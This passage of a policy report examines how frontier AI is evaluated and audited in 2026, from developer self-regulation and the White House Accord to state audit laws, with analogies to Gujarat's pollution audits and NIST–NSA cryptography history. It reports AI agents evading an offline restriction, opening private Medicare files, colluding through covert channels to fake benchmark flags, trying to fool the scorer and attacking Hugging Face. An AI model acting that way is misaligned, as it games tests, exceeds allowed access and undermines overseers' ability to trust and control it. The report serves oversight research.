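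OpenAI also interrupted training twice. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The second interruption came on 20 September, after an agent in training got around a restriction meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then suspended other training, testing and use of its most powerful models wherever they could operate external tools, until it had added further precautions.

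No outside agency was watching, so none could have responded that quickly. But two and a half hours is a long time to leave an agent running after an alarm, and OpenAI alone decided when its precautions were good enough to resume.

### A dropped pledge and a late warning

A company can also relax its own rules. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

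A serious argument for the change is that if the most careful company stops and the others continue, the frontier may pass to companies with weaker safeguards. But the new policy doesn't call for a pause when several companies have models of similar ability, because none has a significant lead, and that kind of race makes companies cut corners. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the whole industry to slow down, which fits the argument for the change. At the time, METR was working inside Anthropic and finding that development had roughly doubled in speed.

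Version 3.0 also changed how Anthropic reaches its conclusions. *Section 2*, hugobowne's summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, describes a shift from pass-or-fail thresholds to overall assessments of risk. This may be more honest, since a model's abilities rarely change all at once, but it also makes it harder for an outsider to use a result to show that the company has broken its promise.

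Anthropic keeps revising its thresholds. By August, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), it had updated those for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, along with its rules on redaction and review. Updating a threshold can make it stricter or clearer, and a fixed one would soon be out of date. But Anthropic is revising its definition of dangerous AI research while its own models get closer to meeting it, and no regulator has to approve the changes.

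Self-regulation also lets a company decide when to tell people about an incident, and the company has a reason to wait because the news will embarrass it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI delayed telling Australia. A company may need time to establish what its agent did, but until it reports the incident, the people responsible for the files can't investigate it themselves or warn anyone affected.

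### The White House Accord

In the United States, the federal government's main response to the summer's incidents was to ask companies to organise their self-regulation better. On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Elon Musk for xAI. The sixth was Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, makes many of the chips that the others rely on. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the four layers of control that the companies promised:

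- technical controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure someone fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor

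The signatories also promised that their models would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The promise was clearly a response to what OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had done in the months before.

The outside auditor would add to existing checks, because METR's work on Opus 5.5 would not meet the third commitment. METR tested what the model could do. An auditor under the accord would have to examine whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, which requires access to the company as well as the model. In OpenAI's September incident, such an auditor might have asked why it took two and a half hours to act on the alert.

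Each company decides what its controls are intended to do, so an auditor could confirm that Anthropic's filters work as designed without considering whether CB-2 is a sensible threshold. The accord does not create a common auditor or a standard testing method, though the companies are supposed to develop standards together at regular meetings. Each company's auditor reports to its board committee, and the signatories did not promise to publish the findings.

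*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported the next day that the accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it sets no legal penalty for a company that ignores it, and the administration has not announced how it will monitor compliance. The text leaves open the possibility that Congress or regulators will later turn the four layers into law. If they do, the companies will already have built the internal teams and board committees that a regulator would want to question. Until then, outsiders cannot reliably find out whether those committees meet.

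### How far to trust a company's own tests

The case for self-evaluation is strongest during training. Only the developer can test a half-finished model every week, monitor its agents continuously and stop a training run the same day it finds a problem. An outside evaluator who arrives two weeks before release can't replace that work. Developers also pay for the work, and they have a reason to do it well because a disaster would drive away customers and invite regulation.

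AI developers also publish some unflattering results. Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5, tested as an agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products, refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A company has little reason to invent a fault in its own product, so such admissions deserve more trust than its reassurances.

The reassurances are harder to assess because the company profits if people believe them. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while it judged its own models. As tests stop separating safe models from dangerous ones, the conclusion depends more on how employees interpret the evidence, and their employer wants to release the model. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, complains that the model had become too good for Anthropic's tests of autonomous AI research, leaving the company "going on vibes".

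The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 shows how outsiders can be left relying on a developer's own account of its safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets past a model's safeguards on many different requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. OpenAI released the model to the public even though UK AISI could not properly test that version.

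OpenAI may well have been right, and Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the article, accepts that GPT-5.5 might have been entirely safe. He objects that a private company was "grading its own homework" and then making the final decision. His objection to letting developers judge and decide alone would apply even if their tests were excellent. Boeing's simulator test of MCAS, for example, was a good test, but Boeing did not tell the FAA the result.

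## Can private evaluators do a public agency's work?

Developers that want someone else to check their safety claims usually turn to private evaluators. These evaluators can build tests and read transcripts, but they cannot force a company to give them access, and they often need its permission to publish their findings.

### Who the evaluators are

METR, the non-profit that tested Claude Opus 5.5, relies mainly on donations. It accepts free use of models from the companies it assesses, but not payment. Apollo Research, based in London, tests whether models deceive the people supervising them. In 2025 it advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic published that advice in the model's system card. Redwood Research, another non-profit, studies how to use AI systems safely when nobody can be sure of their intentions.

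Irregular and Scale AI do business with the developers whose models they test. One developer, Meta, bought 49 per cent of Scale in 2025.

Private evaluators all need a developer's agreement to test an unreleased model. The developer decides which version they see, for how long and with which safeguards removed. It can also end the arrangement by not inviting the evaluator back. An evaluator can refuse terms it dislikes, but then the public learns even less.

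### An accident investigation on the company's terms

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates. The manufacturer helps establish the facts, but the board decides what to examine, can subpoena evidence and writes the report.

AI has no such board. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate. Their 91-page report appeared on the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

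The attack grew out of ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a known weakness in a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened. Some tasks were impossible because nobody could exploit the weakness. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave each other messages in the system from which they installed software. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

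Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags without doing the tasks. They could probably have cheated successfully then, but they wrongly believed the automated scorer would read their transcripts to see how they had obtained each flag, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer or tamper with the records. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly, it seems, to find out how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers.

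An accident board would try to provide this kind of explanation, and the investigators had to press for the evidence behind it. OpenAI first gave them two days and about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. They pointed out gaps, so OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to its author. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board.

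Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and METR could not rule out that Sol had lied. In six days, the investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided for free, equal to 4 per cent of CAISI's annual appropriation. A public agency would need either a much larger budget or free computing from the company it was investigating.

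OpenAI also limited the investigators' questions. They could ask what the agents had done and why, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate, whether its planned fixes would work or how agents had later compromised its own infrastructure. Congressional investigators of the 737 MAX learned most from evidence about Boeing's internal decisions, and OpenAI's terms excluded that kind of evidence. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* discusses why the safeguards failed, and the company hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. METR did not see that report before publication and did not check its claims.

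OpenAI had the right to redact the investigators' report. The investigators' one protection was a statement at the top saying whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the two sides could not agree how to describe. They said it had not, apart from the redactions noted in the text. Such a statement cannot reveal what was removed, but it makes it harder for a company to hide that the missing material is important.

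METR's staff acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. OpenAI had not paid them, but evaluators can depend on a company for access as well as money.

A commenter on the online forum LessWrong, where a copy of the report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* was posted, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the NTSB, by law if companies would not agree. METR itself wants deeper investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would examine whether particular training runs had taught a model to misbehave and whether the developer's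 remedies would work. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### A chemistry test for the government

Scale's work with CAISI is a better example of a private company doing part of a public task while the government keeps the rest. The two signed a research agreement in February 2025. Scale knew how to build high-quality tests, and CAISI knew more about the risks. FedScoop reports that Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry.

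The result was the DualChem benchmark. Experts wrote or selected its 600 questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The models Scale tested generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about two-thirds. Scale expected models to refuse high-risk, low-benefit questions more often, but found no such pattern.

Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train their models on them. A useful test requires this, but Scale also sells training data to developers, so CAISI has to trust the company to keep the two businesses separate.

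Max Fenkell, who runs Scale's government relations, said the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. He also said Scale could "easily" build such tests in any area the government cared about. Writing them may be easy, although DualChem took more than a year and a half from the agreement to publication. CAISI would still need specialists in each area to interpret the scores.

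### When a test harms someone outside it

Evaluators can also cause the kind of incident they are trying to prevent. OpenAI was running ExploitGym itself when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Models reached real outside systems during other tests in 2026, including some that developers ran with Irregular. UK AISI had the same problem in its own cyber tests.

These incidents suggest that people who are good at measuring a model's hacking skills may still be poor at containing it. Faulty tasks also contributed to both the OpenAI and the UK AISI cases. An agent with an impossible task and a way onto the internet has a reason to look for help outside the test. The incidents give no reason to think that either public or private evaluators are more careful.

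A public institute may find it easier to admit its mistakes, as UK AISI did in a detailed report. A private evaluator working under a confidentiality agreement might need its client's consent to do the same, and the client would have its own reputation to protect.

### What happens when the tested company pays

An auditor who depends on a company's fees has a reason to avoid reporting bad news. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured the damage this can do and tested a remedy with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

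Since 1996, Gujarat had required its dirtier plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Plants that reported a price paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) per audit. Taking the samples and having a laboratory analyse them usually cost more than that, so auditors were probably inventing some of their readings.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

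- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter 35,000 and the rest 40,000.

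To measure false reporting under the old system, the researchers also sent the colleges to some of the plants that still used it. At those plants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution standard. Auditors often put the figure just below the limit, where it would attract less attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the improvement held when the researchers compared each firm's work under one system with its work under the other. Auditors became more truthful because their incentives changed, not because honest firms replaced dishonest ones. The plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

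Gujarat's old system had rules against dishonesty. The regulator certified auditors every two years, banned plants from using the same firm for more than three years in a row and could decertify any who filed a false report. These rules failed while plants chose and paid their own auditors and hardly anyone repeated the measurements.

### How far Gujarat's lesson applies to AI

The experiment is strong evidence that incentives can corrupt technical work, even when auditors are qualified and risk legal penalties. But Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so they could not tell how much each contributed, and they warned that the results might not apply in other industries.

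Repeating a measurement is much easier at a factory than in AI evaluation. Two engineers can sample the same wastewater and compare their results. A second AI evaluator could rerun a random sample of hacking tests if both evaluators used the same model, tools and token limits. But rerunning tests can't confirm whether Anthropic was right that a model had not reached CB-2, because there is no agreed score for that threshold.

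Credit ratings are a closer parallel to that kind of judgement. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia, who compared an agency that companies pay to rate them with one that investors pay. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

Random assignment also depends on having enough evaluators. Forty-two audit firms took part in the first year in Gujarat. If only three organisations can test a frontier model for some danger, choosing among them at random offers little protection, since each will expect to be assigned the same developer again soon.

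Gujarat's plants also had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity. In the United States, an honest report about a dangerous model may have no effect unless the developer decides to act.

Some people have proposed a common fund to pay AI evaluators so that they no longer depend on the developer's money. METR already works without that money and still worries about losing access. To deal with both problems, someone other than the developer would have to choose the evaluator, and the developer could not be allowed to refuse it.

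### What Illinois and California require

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. From 1 January 2028, companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year. Many of the act's other duties come from earlier laws in California and New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

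The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, which seems to bar Scale from auditing Meta, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the state.

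These are better terms than METR had at OpenAI, because a developer cannot avoid the audit or limit it to seven agreed questions. The auditor checks whether the company has met the law's rules on safety frameworks and transparency, including whether it follows its own framework. But the law doesn't require the auditor to test the model and, like the White House Accord, it lets the company set the thresholds.

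Illinois's AI safety law sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest the audit rule covers, $3 million is 0.6 per cent of that revenue. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

California has focused on the auditors. In September its governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405, neither of which requires a developer to hire an auditor. SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". The agency will judge their expertise, methods and independence, and set up procedures for suspending those that fall short. An earlier analysis, the California Assembly's *SB 813*, described them as "super-auditors"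 that could assess whether a model goes beyond the legal minimum.

A developer that volunteers for an audit gets a modest benefit. If someone sues over harm from its model, a court can consider an audit that followed a recognised standard, though the audit won't settle the case. The developer may pay the verifier at market rates as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits covered by the law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), people can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate auditors, remove them and refer cases to the attorney general. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The official digest of the final law lists a ban only while the audit is under way, so an auditor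 may be able to accept a job soon after finishing a favourable report.

| | Gujarat's old system | Gujarat's experiment | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | The developer | The developer, if it wants an audit |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | The developer | The developer |
| May pay depend on the findings? | It could in practice | Only on their accuracy | No | No |
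| Who repeats the work | Rarely anyone | Engineering colleges, for 20 per cent of readings | No routine check | No routine check |
| Action against bad auditors | Loss of certification | Lower pay in the second year; loss of certification | Penalties target the developer | Suspension or removal from the state's list |

Both states have banned the crudest way to buy a good result, but an auditor still knows that the company it audits will decide whether to hire it next year. California's power to remove auditors resembles a safeguard Gujarat already had. Neither state has adopted random assignment or routine repeat checks, so an overly lenient auditor might never be caught.

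State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said he acted because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks, according to his office's statement *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

### Evaluators inside the company

Developers have also offered to bring in outside evaluators. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to host embedded evaluators, who work within the company over a longer period. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the pledge. Later that month, all six signatories of the White House Accord also promised to bring in outside auditors.

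METR's stay at Anthropic from August to October gives some idea of what embedding evaluators in a company can add. METR could study unreleased models and question staff, but Anthropic's redactions kept it from telling the public much of what it learned.

Embedded evaluators resemble the inspectors that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at every American nuclear plant. But those inspectors work for the government, and a power company cannot send them away. The commission also limits how long inspectors stay at one plant so that they don't grow too close to its staff. An evaluator who works beside a developer's staff for months could face the same risk.

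In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory tests by qualified third parties, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Under his proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw dangerous models. Amodei's example was the FAA, which had that kind of power over the 737 MAX but did not understand MCAS well enough to use it.

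### Who checks the auditors

Congress dealt with this question in accounting after the Enron scandal. In 2002 it put the auditors of public companies under a separate non-profit body, which decides who may audit those companies, investigates the auditors and sets fines. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

California's register is the closest equivalent for AI, but it may not open until a year after Illinois's first audits are due. Until then, Illinois developers will have to decide for themselves which auditors have the "demonstrated competence" the law requires. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst quoted by MLex (2026), expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit" and sees California's laws as a first step towards further requirements.

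Supervising auditors also takes capacity. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported that an earlier version of the register of AI auditors would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. The upper figure is as much as Congress gave CAISI for 2026 to test the models.

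## What happened when defence bodies took on civilian work?

A government that has no capable civilian agency for a task can give it to the military or the intelligence services rather than to a company. The United States did this in computer security, a field that NIST and the NSA have shared, not always willingly, since the 1970s. NIST is CAISI's parent agency, and the NSA's director now judges AI models' cyber capabilities under EO 14409.

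### A stronger cipher with a shorter key

The NSA says its two main missions are exploiting foreign communications and protecting American information systems. Both require the same knowledge, since people who break codes know what makes a code hard to break. But the missions conflict. A hidden weakness in a popular product helps the NSA listen to foreigners who use it, but also puts Americans who use it at risk.

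An early example is the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, adopted in 1977 for unclassified government data. One of the best accounts of the NSA's part in it is in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a review of NIST's cryptography work by its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, a group of outside advisers. The committee recruited seven experts, who each wrote a separate report.

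The bureau started from an IBM design and consulted the NSA, which suggested changes to the S-boxes, the tables that the cipher uses to substitute one group of bits for another. Nobody explained the changes, and outsiders suspected that they hid a weakness. Years later, academic cryptographers discovered differential cryptanalysis, an attack that compares how small changes to a message alter its encrypted form. The new S-boxes resisted this attack and IBM's original ones did not, so the NSA's changes had protected the public from it before it was publicly known.

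The NSA also wanted a shorter key, the secret number that locks and unlocks a message. An attacker can try every possible key, and each bit removed halves the number to try. According to Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist and one of the seven reviewers, the agencies cut the key from a proposed 64 bits to 56, which made this attack 256 times easier. Felten knew of no technical reason for the cut. Another reviewer, Steven Lipner of Microsoft, thought shorter keys made the cipher easier to build into the chips of the time. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, estimated from the growth in computing power that a 56-bit key was adequate only until 1977, the year the standard came out.

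DES was therefore stronger against a clever attack and weaker against one that needed mainly computing power, which the NSA had in abundance.

### The NSA gains a say over civilian systems

Until 1984, the Defense Department set security standards for classified information and the Bureau of Standards set them for unclassified information. Cold War Daily's *NSDD-145* (2016), drawing on a history by the journalist Fred Kaplan, traces the end of this division to the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer. After watching it, President Reagan asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether this could really happen.

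In September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*. It covered sensitive unclassified information as well as secrets. It made the NSA's director the "National Manager" for the security of government computers and telecommunications, with authority to approve all standards, look for weaknesses in agencies' systems and review their security budgets every year.

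The Bureau of Standards could still issue computer security standards, but only with the approval of a steering group chaired by the president's national security adviser. The group included the secretaries of State, the Treasury and Defense and the head of the CIA, but not the secretary of Commerce, who was responsible for the bureau. Among other limits, the directive barred the NSA from inspecting another department's facilities without permission from that department's head.

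The film may explain Reagan's interest, but not why the NSA got the job. *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a page by the privacy group EPIC, quotes a memo that EPIC obtained through a freedom of information request. In the memo, Clinton Brooks, a special assistant to the NSA's director, wrote that the NSA had "engineered" the directive and that it had removed the Bureau of Standards from the work. This is one official's account, but he had no obvious reason to make his own agency look power-hungry. The NSA had more expertise than the bureau, and it also sought the authority.

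In June 1985, GAO, Congress's auditor, called the directive a positive step (*The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies*). But by October it was warning that the directive did not settle which tasks belonged to the Defense Department and which to civilian agencies.

A year later, the administration used the directive to issue the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information in Federal Government* (1986). The policy defined sensitive information so broadly that it could include economic, industrial and agricultural data. Librarians, database companies and members of Congress worried that the security agencies would control information that had never been secret, and the White House withdrew the policy in 1987.

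### Congress gives the work to NIST

Congress responded with the Computer Security Act of 1987. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987) describes a bill to create a standards programme at the bureau and to train the people who ran federal computers. The act made the bureau, which became NIST in 1988, responsible for security standards for sensitive unclassified systems. It could draw on the NSA's advice where appropriate. The secretary of Commerce would issue the standards, and only the president could reject or change them. The president could not delegate that power and had to tell two congressional committees after using it.

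The act moved the authority to NIST, but the government's cryptographers stayed at the NSA. NIST had far fewer specialists and much less money for the work, and Congress did not give it enough to catch up. In 2014 the outside reviewers were still telling NIST to hire more cryptographers.

### The 1989 memorandum

In March 1989, little more than a year after the act became law, NIST and the NSA signed a memorandum on how to carry it out. Raymond Kammer, NIST's acting director, said the memorandum provided a structure for discussing conflicts between national security and civilian needs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989).

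The memorandum set up a working group of three people from each agency. The group would review NIST's plans for new security techniques before the public saw them, to make sure they were consistent with national security. If the agencies could not agree within 60 days, either could take the dispute to the secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and it could then go to the president. NIST could not proceed until the dispute was settled.

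In *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, Socolar (1989) told Congress for the GAO that the memorandum seemed to give the NSA more than the advisory role set out in the act. If the NSA objected to a NIST proposal, the president could reject it before the Commerce secretary had issued anything, so Congress might never hear about it. The memorandum also committed NIST to accept the NSA's security ratings of computer systems without evaluating the systems itself, and to ask for the NSA's help on all cryptographic matters. It listed research for the NSA to do but none for NIST.

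NIST's officials read the memorandum more narrowly. They thought the working group would review only proposals for new research and had no power over standards. Socolar replied that even on this reading, the NSA could delay a project that NIST thought worthwhile. He accepted that NIST might exercise strong control in practice, whatever the document said.

Congress had put NIST, a civilian agency, in charge, but NIST gave up part of its independence by agreeing to stop work whenever the NSA objected. NIST lacked expertise in cryptography and needed the NSA's help, which explains why it would agree to ask for advice but not why it would accept that condition.

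In 1990 the White House replaced NSDD-145 with a directive on national security systems. NIST (1991) assured federal agencies that this directive and the 1987 act had clarified who did what. The memorandum stayed in force until 2010. Its replacement kept the joint review before publication but dropped the clause that stopped NIST's work during a dispute.

### The Clipper chip

During the 1990s NIST issued two standards that followed the NSA's priorities more closely than their users'. Companies wanted a public-key method, which lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key. The NSA designed a standard that could sign a message to prove who sent it, but could not help keep it secret. Lipner recalled that industry suspected the NSA of trying to slow the spread of encryption, and almost everyone chose a rival method called RSA.

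The other standard grew out of a portable device that AT&T had designed to encrypt phone calls with DES. Before selling it widely, the company switched to a government-designed chip called Clipper, which the White House announced in 1993. Clipper used a classified cipher with an 80-bit key, so it was much harder to break than DES. But two government agencies, one of them NIST, would each hold part of a master key for every device. If a court ordered a wiretap, they would combine the parts so the police could listen.

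Clipper's supporters had a reasonable case. The chip protected against criminals and foreign spies better than DES did, and police could listen only with a court order. The government also made it easy to export, unlike devices that used DES. But buyers had to trust a cipher that no independent expert could examine, and foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone whose calls the US government could decrypt. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use the chip's encryption without giving the government access. Ron Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA and another of the 2014 reviewers, called the standard a "double failure", in politics and in engineering.

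After 1987 the NSA could not issue civilian standards in its own name, but NIST could. NIST used that authority to make Clipper a federal standard, although its own staff had not produced the design. The public could not check the design because the published standard left out the classified details.

### How a random-number generator can hide a back door

Encryption needs keys that nobody can guess, so computers need unpredictable numbers. A pseudorandom generator produces them from a secret number called its state. At each step, it uses the state to calculate an output and a new state. Security software often sends some of these outputs openly when it starts a connection, so the generator is secure only if nobody can work out its state from an output.

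Dual_EC_DRBG, a generator that the NSA proposed, did these calculations with points on an elliptic curve. A computer can easily multiply such a point by a whole number to get another point. Going backwards, from the two points to the number, would take longer than anyone could wait. The standard supplied two fixed points, P and Q. When the state was *s*, the generator worked as follows:

- It calculated *s*Q and used most of the digits of that point's horizontal coordinate as the output.
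- It calculated *s*P and used that point's horizontal coordinate as the next state.

Suppose the person who supplied the points had picked a secret number *d* and set P equal to *d*Q. That person sees an output, works out the point *s*Q and multiplies it by *d*:

*d* × *s*Q = *s* × *d*Q = *s*P

The horizontal coordinate of *s*P is the generator's next state, so the person can predict every later output, including any secret keys, without finding *s*. Everyone else sees two ordinary points, and to find *d* they would have to solve the problem that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time.

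The generator normally left out 16 bits of each coordinate, so someone who knew *d* would have to try up to 65,536 values for the missing bits and check each against the next output. An ordinary computer can do that quickly. Each extra bit left out would double the work, so a generator that discarded many more bits would have been safe even from someone who knew *d*.

### How Dual_EC_DRBG became a standard

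The generator went through X9, a private committee that writes standards for the financial industry, before NIST adopted it. X9 added it to a draft in 2003. In October 2004, NIST staff asked the security company Cygnacom where the points had come from. According to Preneel, Cygnacom answered that the NSA had said not to talk about it.

In 2005 members of the committee learned that whoever chose the points could have built in a back door. That January, two cryptographers had applied for a patent that described the problem and a way to avoid it. In 2006 researchers found a separate fault. The generator's outputs were not quite random and failed statistical tests. Discarding more bits would have fixed this and also closed the possible back door. The NSA said the fix was unnecessary, and NIST accepted that.

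NIST published the standard in 2006 with Dual_EC_DRBG as one of four generators. To address the possible back door, the standard let users create their own points. But it advised them to keep the original ones, and NIST certified only products that included those. The NSA defended the original points by saying that existing equipment already used them. Preneel found this argument very weak, because two machines can communicate even if they use different random number generators.

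In August 2007, two researchers described the possible back door at a major cryptography conference. NIST told a critic it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret number, and it kept the standard. More than 50 certified products came to include the generator, and some versions of a widely used software library from the company RSA used it by default.

In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden described an NSA programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence technical standards. NIST responded within days by advising people to stop using the generator.

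### What the reviewers said about NIST and the NSA

The seven reviewers had no direct proof of a back door, and nobody has published the secret number. Felten thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had built a back door, and Rivest thought it "almost certain". Lipner was more cautious and saw no clear sign of deliberate sabotage in NIST's account of events. Felten believed that NIST had acted in good faith. Preneel said he could not tell whether anyone at NIST had been complicit, because he had not seen the original documents.

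The reviewers were much surer about why NIST had failed to stop it. NIST had no expert on elliptic curves while it was writing the standard. Its staff were pressed for time and concentrated on the generators they understood, leaving this one to the NSA. One NIST employee told them that the agency had asked whether there was a back door, when it should have asked whether to adopt a method that could contain one.

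The NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology concluded that NIST could keep seeking the NSA's advice but had to be able to assess it and reject it when necessary. Rivest suggested a team of about 40 cryptographers. He also wanted NIST to ask the NSA whether it knew of weaknesses in any other standard. If the NSA would not answer, he wanted NIST to treat every standard with significant NSA input as suspect unless the standard had a mathematical proof of security.

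More experts would have helped, but NIST could have recognised this danger without its own elliptic-curve specialist, because outsiders had pointed it out before publication. The fix was also easy. Felten noted that NIST could have generated new points at random in a public ceremony, so that nobody could know a secret number connecting them. NIST's lack of expertise therefore better explains how the generator got into the draft than why NIST kept it for seven years after publication, when it was relying on the NSA's word despite specific warnings.

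A back door can also help people other than its builder. Felten warned that a company, or a malicious insider, could replace the standard's points with others. In December 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Juniper had used Dual_EC_DRBG with its own Q, and researchers found that someone had replaced that Q with another. Whoever did it could probably read traffic that Juniper's customers believed was private.

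### Did the work return to NIST?

NIST had already shown that it could produce an excellent cipher with few staff of its own. In 1997 it invited cryptographers around the world to propose a replacement for DES. They spent years attacking one another's designs in public, and NIST chose one by two Belgians as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the US government also uses for classified information. Rivest called AES "perhaps the jewel" of NIST's standards.

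NIST, a small agency, produced both AES and the standard that contained Dual_EC_DRBG within about five years. The main difference was that anyone could attack a proposed AES design, whereas X9's drafts were available mainly to members and paying customers. But competitions like the one for AES take years and a lot of effort, so NIST cannot hold one for every standard. Preneel thought the number of documents NIST issued had already worn out the researchers who might have reviewed them.

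After the review, NIST (2015) put another $6 million into its cryptographic work and began revising its memorandum with the NSA. It removed Dual_EC_DRBG from the draft of the new standard and promised to publish comments from the NSA along with everyone else's, unless the law prevented it. It also proposed to withdraw the Clipper standard, more than 20 years after the chip was introduced.

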